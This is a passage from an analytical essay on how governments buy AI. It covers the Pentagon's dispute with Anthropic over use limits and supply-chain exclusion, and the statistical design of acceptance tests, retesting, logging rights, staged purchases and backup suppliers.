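OpenAI says it can monitor use of its models, run classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests) and check that nobody crosses its red lines. Although its wording is weaker, OpenAI may therefore have the better means of enforcement, because a filter can stop a request before any harm is done. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but Tillipman thinks they may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement. She also points out an unresolved conflict between the safeguards and the any-lawful-use term, which arises if a filter blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would want the filter removed. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government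 to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

### A limit on use is not evidence of safety

Neither company's terms would tell a commander whether a model works. Suppose a model examines images of 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It correctly flags 19 of those, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 980 civilian vehicles:

0.02 × 980 ≈ 20

About half of the 39 flagged vehicles are therefore civilian. An any-lawful-use term does not reveal this. A ban on autonomous weapons would put a person between the model and the weapon, which helps if that person checks each vehicle carefully but helps much less if they trust the list. The military has to test the model on vehicles it has already identified to discover the problem. It also needs a requirement in the contract, such as no more than one civilian vehicle in every 100 flagged, so that it can reject a model that fails.

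The Pentagon had a way to get such evidence about Claude. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, using prompts that resembled real tasks. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Michael did not mention them in his memo or explain why they would miss a hidden fault.

At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns are good reasons to test every vendor's models, but excluding one vendor does little to address them, because the replacement is unpredictable too. Dunbar argued that the Pentagon could address doubts about future versions through ordinary purchasing decisions, without blacklisting the company.

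The two sides might have compromised on autonomous weapons if they had treated the issue as a question of evidence. Anthropic could have agreed to lift its ban for a particular weapon once Claude passed a test both sides accepted. This would not have settled the argument over surveillance, where accuracy was not Anthropic's main concern.

The exclusion removed one company's limits on use. This suggests that a vendor's own limits are an unreliable safeguard, because the buyer can switch to a vendor without them. The exclusion is not direct evidence that military AI has become less safe, since it did not change how the Pentagon tests models.

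### Whether a contract should settle the question

Tillipman argues that both companies were negotiating over questions that belong in legislation. A law follows public debate, applies to every vendor and is hard to change quickly, whereas a contract binds only its signatories and may never be made public. OpenAI's amendment illustrates her point, since its chief executive announced new terms on military surveillance in a social media post after a few days of protest.

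She also doubts that contracts provide adequate remedies. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek money later. Reports suggest that many AI deals are other transaction agreements, which lack even those dispute rules unless the parties add them. Paying the vendor two years later also wouldn't help the people the military had watched in the meantime.

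Her argument counts against Anthropic's bans as much as against OpenAI's reference to existing law. In both cases a company and a government department were bargaining over the privacy of people who had no part in the negotiation. The main difficulty is that Congress might take years to pass a law on AI surveillance, and until then a contract may be the only source of limits beyond those in current law.

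The argument is also much weaker for other kinds of safety requirements. The acceptable error rate for a benefits assistant, for example, depends on the product and the agency's work. Congress can't write a separate test for every model an agency buys, so officials can reasonably set that rate in a contract.

### What competition did to the limits

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Having several bidders usually helps a buyer, because it can reject terms it dislikes, but here the terms were limits that Anthropic considered necessary for safety. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, a company that insists on a limit will tend to lose the sale to one that doesn't.

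Other customers pushed for stricter terms. The boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store, and OpenAI tightened its terms within days. As contract theory suggests, a company with many customers has a reputation to protect. But that concern can influence the terms only when those customers hear about them, and most military contracts get far less publicity than this one did.

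Claude wasn't easy to replace, despite competition. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it. In April, weeks after the exclusion, the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

In ordinary competition, Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business to another vendor. The supply-chain label went further, and it could affect what other vendors are willing to say. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

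Anthropic's exclusion may matter more for safety than the loss of the two bans, because it could discourage vendors from disclosing a model's weaknesses. Buyers depend on vendors to tell them where a model fails, as Amodei did when he warned about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can reply that it excluded Anthropic over its terms and its conduct, not for admitting a weakness, and the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had not retaliated. A cautious vendor might still keep its doubts about a model to itself.

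## Which purchasing practices keep a buyer able to demand safety?

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other vendors were willing to take its place. An agency that wants more safety than a vendor offers needs the same ability to drop the vendor, and evidence good enough to justify doing so. The most dependable practices therefore need little or no agreement from the vendor. The main ones are testing the product on the agency's own work and keeping an alternative ready.

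| Practice | Main cost | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Salaries for scarce specialists | No effect |
| Acceptance test on the agency's own cases | Weeks of marking | The agency can test anything it can get an account for, and decline the rest |
| Rights to data and logs | Negotiation, and perhaps fewer bidders | The agency has only what it records itself |
| Retesting after updates | More marking for each version | The agency must test after the switch instead of before it |
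| Buying in stages | A slower start | The agency can stop at the last stage it paid for |
| Second supplier and tested exit | Two security reviews and two sets of connections | The agency switches, if the other vendor accepts the term |
| Joint purchasing | Time to agree on terms | Refusing costs the vendor more sales, but it still can |

Most of the evidence comes from officials describing their own purchases. GAO thought it was too soon to tell which approaches to buying AI work best.

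### Staff who can set a test and judge the result

An informed buyer has enough technical staff of its own to write requirements and judge the supplier's evidence. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who were buying AI to help assess benefit claims, told GAO they struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few experts.

The Pentagon's Maven programme began without well-defined requirements because officials wanted new capabilities quickly. They then found they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. The programme has since built teams of computer scientists, software engineers and testers, and added performance measures to its later contracts. A buyer can apparently regain some control after a vendor-led start, although this account comes from Maven's own officials and doesn't show that the models became more accurate.

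The UK's Ministry of Defence wants to become "an intelligent customer of AI". In April 2026 it opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Its contracts above £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that training has not kept up, and cites a parliamentary inquiry that found AI experts had little influence on purchasing decisions. Faster buying makes this lack of expertise a bigger problem, because officials have less time to learn what to ask. CSIS suggests borrowing experts from industry and universities for fixed terms. That would help quickly, but some of these experts would be judging companies they might later work for.

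### An acceptance test for benefit claims

Suppose the benefits agency wants an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, to read each claim, check it against the rules and decide whether to pay. The agency defines a serious error as refusing an eligible person or paying an ineligible one. It wants 95 percent confidence that serious errors occur in under 1 percent of claims.

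The agency runs the agent on past claims for which its staff have established the right answer. Imagine an agent with a true error rate of exactly 1 percent, just too high to accept. It has a 0.99 chance of avoiding a serious error on one claim, and a 0.99 × 0.99 chance on two. Its chance of getting through n claims without a serious error is 0.99^n. The agency wants an agent this bad to pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

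0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

The agency therefore needs 299 claims with no serious error. If it allows one, it must add the chance of exactly one error:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 473. The longer test is fairer to good products:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing 299 claims with none | Chance of passing 473 claims with at most one |
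|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

An agent ten times better than the agency requires would fail the 299-claim test about one time in four. Adding 174 claims to the test would reduce that chance to about one in twelve.

Even a serious-error rate just under 1 percent may be too high, because at 1,000 claims a day it means almost ten serious errors daily. To show that the rate is under 0.1 percent, the agency needs to check about 3,000 claims and find no serious error. If an experienced caseworker takes half an hour to establish the right answer and check the agent's answer against it, 299 claims take one person four weeks and 3,000 take about 40 weeks.

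Real trials can be smaller. An Australian agency tried a language model on 268 past applications from technology suppliers, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*. Even with no errors, a trial of that size would rule out only error rates above 1.1 percent. The agency planned to pair the model with a human assessor, so it may not have needed a lower error rate.

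The arithmetic assumes the test claims are independent. Suppose 300 claims consist of 30 situations, each repeated ten times with different names. The agent will probably treat all ten copies alike, so the agency learns about as much as it would from 30 claims. If the agent makes no errors, the agency can then rule out only error rates above 9.5 percent.

The test claims must also be representative of the agent's future work. Suppose 5 percent of claims concern disability, and the agent makes serious errors on one in ten of those and on no others. Its overall serious-error rate is 0.5 percent, which meets the agency's requirement. To keep such an agent from passing, the agency needs a separate limit for disability claims and 299 disability claims to test it on.

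Vendors' published scores are a poor substitute for an agency's own tests. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI agents don't meet the needs of public bodies. GAO reports that OMB tells agencies that do their own evaluations to use data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles what the system will process in use. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the test cases pass through those servers too, so the agency should use new cases each time or forbid the vendor to keep them.

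### When the model changes every month

If the vendor updates the agent every month, the agency needs 12 tests a year. At 299 claims per test, that means marking 3,588 claims a year, which takes about 1,800 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The stricter limit of 0.1 percent requires about 36,000 claims a year and ten full-time jobs.

Repeated testing also produces more wrong verdicts. An agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent has a 97 percent chance of failing at least one of twelve 299-claim tests, and an agent with an error rate of 1 percent has a 46 percent chance of passing at least one of the twelve. The agency has to decide in advance what happens after a failure, because a vendor that may try again has a 14 percent chance of getting the agent with the 1 percent error rate through within three attempts.

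If the vendor lets customers stay on a fixed version, the agency can save work by skipping some updates until the vendor retires that version. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, gives the example of a Claude model dated September 2025, which Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice. An agency using it would have had those 61 days to test a replacement and get it through security approval. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tools on the same day, so an agency that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests as well.

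The side-by-side trial in GSA's clause can be as short as 15 days for a minor update, or about 11 working days. Two people would have to mark claims full time to finish a 299-claim test in that period. Zava points out that a company reselling another developer's model has a weaker duty. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the new version when it becomes available.

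The agency could also test minor updates less thoroughly. CSIS proposes a quick approval route for routine updates and a full one for material changes, such as a new use or a different model design. Because retraining can have unintended effects, the agency can't rely on the vendor to say which updates are routine. It could instead try every update on 59 claims and run the full test if it found a serious error. If it found none, it could be 95 percent confident that the serious error rate was below 5 percent. An agent with a 2 percent rate would still pass about three times in ten.

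The agency can also check 15 randomly chosen decisions each working day, or about 300 in four weeks. The checks cover real, current claims, but a claimant may already have lost money by the time a caseworker finds an error. If the vendor switches versions without warning, the safest response is to send claims back to caseworkers until the new version passes.

GSA does some retesting for other agencies. Officials running its USAi platform told GAO that they run the same performance tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

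### Rights to data and logs

The US disaster agency, FEMA, used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. It couldn't share the results with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the necessary rights when it awarded the contract. For another tool, which helped communities plan for disasters, FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, so it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after award. One would expect this trade-off between speed and safety terms in a vendor-led purchase. FEMA has since retired both tools.

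Abbasi and colleagues suggest a contract clause for software that handles public cases, requiring that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The agency can test this before accepting the software by overriding a few recommendations and checking the log.

GSA's clause also covers agents. According to Zava, the vendor must provide a summary of the steps the agent took, the sources it consulted and the models that handled the work, as far as the system records them. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The benefits agency could therefore learn whether the agent opened the current regulation before refusing a claim, but not why the agent refused it.

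CSIS wants British defence contracts to require vendors to place a model's training data and trained parameters with a neutral third party, so that the ministry could recover them if the vendor failed or refused access. A small defence supplier might agree, but a frontier AI company is unlikely to hand over its most valuable asset for a contract worth a fraction of a percent of its revenue. *Appendix 3*, Australian government guidance on buying AI, tells agencies to require transparency about models and training data, but warns that vendors may object on intellectual property grounds.

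An agency can get around part of this refusal by sending every claim to the agent through its own software, which lets it keep a copy of the inputs and outputs without the vendor's help. If the model is open-weight, the agency also has the trained parameters from the start.

### Buying in stages

In a staged purchase, the agency pays for a small trial first and commits to more only if the product does well. Maven's officials told GAO that they awarded relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested the products before making larger commitments.

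The UK has built a purchase around such a trial. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a tender notice from September 2026, invited suppliers to bid to provide image recognition for drone swarms. The ministry planned a first stage of about four weeks and promised to judge suppliers on how their models performed at a military task, rather than on written proposals alone. Suppliers that progressed would then spend just over two weeks working with military users and more realistic data, and those selected would enter a third stage in early 2027.

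Two rounds of testing in about six weeks suggest that a staged purchase does not have to be slow. But the ministry says it aims to find the strongest suppliers, and the best of ten models may still be too unreliable for an autonomous drone. A minimum standard would rule out such a model.

Buying in stages is useful only if the agency is willing to stop. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. The tool had never gone into full use, and officials had decided that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost.

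The benefits agency could first run the agent on past claims, then have it process live claims alongside caseworkers who still make every decision, and finally let it decide the simplest claims alone. One contract should cover all three stages and let the agency stop after each, because senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that ordinary federal contracts can take two years to award. The agency should also set the pass marks before the trial begins. Otherwise staff may come to rely on the agent before anyone has decided what counts as failure, as could have happened during the one-dollar deals.

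### A second supplier and a tested exit

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is a well-documented example of a government leaving an AI vendor. The Pentagon had six months, until the end of August 2026, to complete the removal. On 10 September, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report, the Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, missing the deadline because the model was part of several systems.

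The move took about seven months, even though the president had ordered it and other vendors already had contracts. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of one's view of the dispute with Anthropic.

Bringing in another supplier also takes time. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). An agency that starts looking for a second supplier only after the first has refused a safety term will probably have to drop the term or go without AI for months.

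The benefits agency should therefore get a second agent through security approval and the acceptance test while it is still happy with the first. Once or twice a year, one office could use the second agent for a week. This drill would reveal problems that a written exit plan can leave out, such as instructions that work well with only one vendor's model. The agency would pay for two tests, two sets of connections and some rarely used accounts.

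Software that makes models interchangeable could reduce switching costs. In December 2026 the UK government announced a £3.1 million contract with the defence technology company Arondite that will let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). In the earlier lock-in example, a switching cost of $400,000 over two years allowed a vendor to refuse a safety test worth up to $200,000 a year. If that cost fell to $40,000, the vendor could refuse only a test worth up to $20,000 a year. The contract is too new to have shown results, and the armed forces may become dependent on Arondite instead.

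### Buying jointly

Adopting another state's contract saves work, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that it can lock many governments into the same terms. If the first state leaves out a right to test the system, every government that adopts the contract lacks that right too, and some AI contracts run for a decade or more.

Agencies can also share test results. If ten offices each test the same version of the agent on 300 claims and find no serious errors in the combined 3,000, they can be confident that the serious error rate is under 0.1 percent. Few of them could afford to test that many claims alone. Sharing results works for offices that apply the same rules to similar claimants, but less well for states with different benefit laws.

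Writing down what went wrong would take very little effort, but GAO found that none of the four agencies it studied did this systematically. FEMA staff knew that the damage-assessment model had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, and FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. Officials from all four agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

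Agencies are starting to get shared help with testing. GAO's draft *Testing and Evaluation Guide*, published in September 2026, sets out how agencies should test off-the-shelf products before buying them. The US standards institute, NIST, has launched a platform that grades AI models in selected areas on data NIST provides only for that purpose, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The platform could help the benefits agency rule out weak models, but the agency would still have to test the rest on its own claims.

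### Do strict demands drive away the best suppliers?

The main objection to these practices is that the best vendors have plenty of other customers and can avoid a demanding one, as some warned GSA they might. An agency that insists on everything might end up with strong rights but a worse and less safe product.

The objection is strong against demands for training data, deposits of trained parameters or changes to a model's behaviour, but much weaker against an acceptance test. When the agency tests an agent on its own claims, the vendor doesn't have to change the product, reveal how it works or do much beyond supplying access. The agency could run the test through an ordinary paid account. If a vendor won't let a customer check the product before a large order, the customer has a good reason to consider other vendors.

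The UK's Ministry of Defence expects its testing platform to attract small firms. A spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that every supplier gets the same problem and is assessed automatically against the same criteria. The expectation is unproven, and a small firm still has to spend staff time on a competition it may lose. But a company with a good model and no reputation should gain more from a fair test than from a contest of written proposals.

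A badly designed test could still deter good vendors. Few companies would want to compete if an agent ten times better than required had a one-in-four chance of failing. The agency can fix this by using the 473-claim test and bears most of the extra cost.

An acceptance test also doesn't make any product safer. If every agent fails, the agency must lower its standard, have staff check each decision, or keep processing claims by hand. It can wait for a better agent if it still employs its caseworkers, but it will find it hard to reject a product that fails if it has already let them go.
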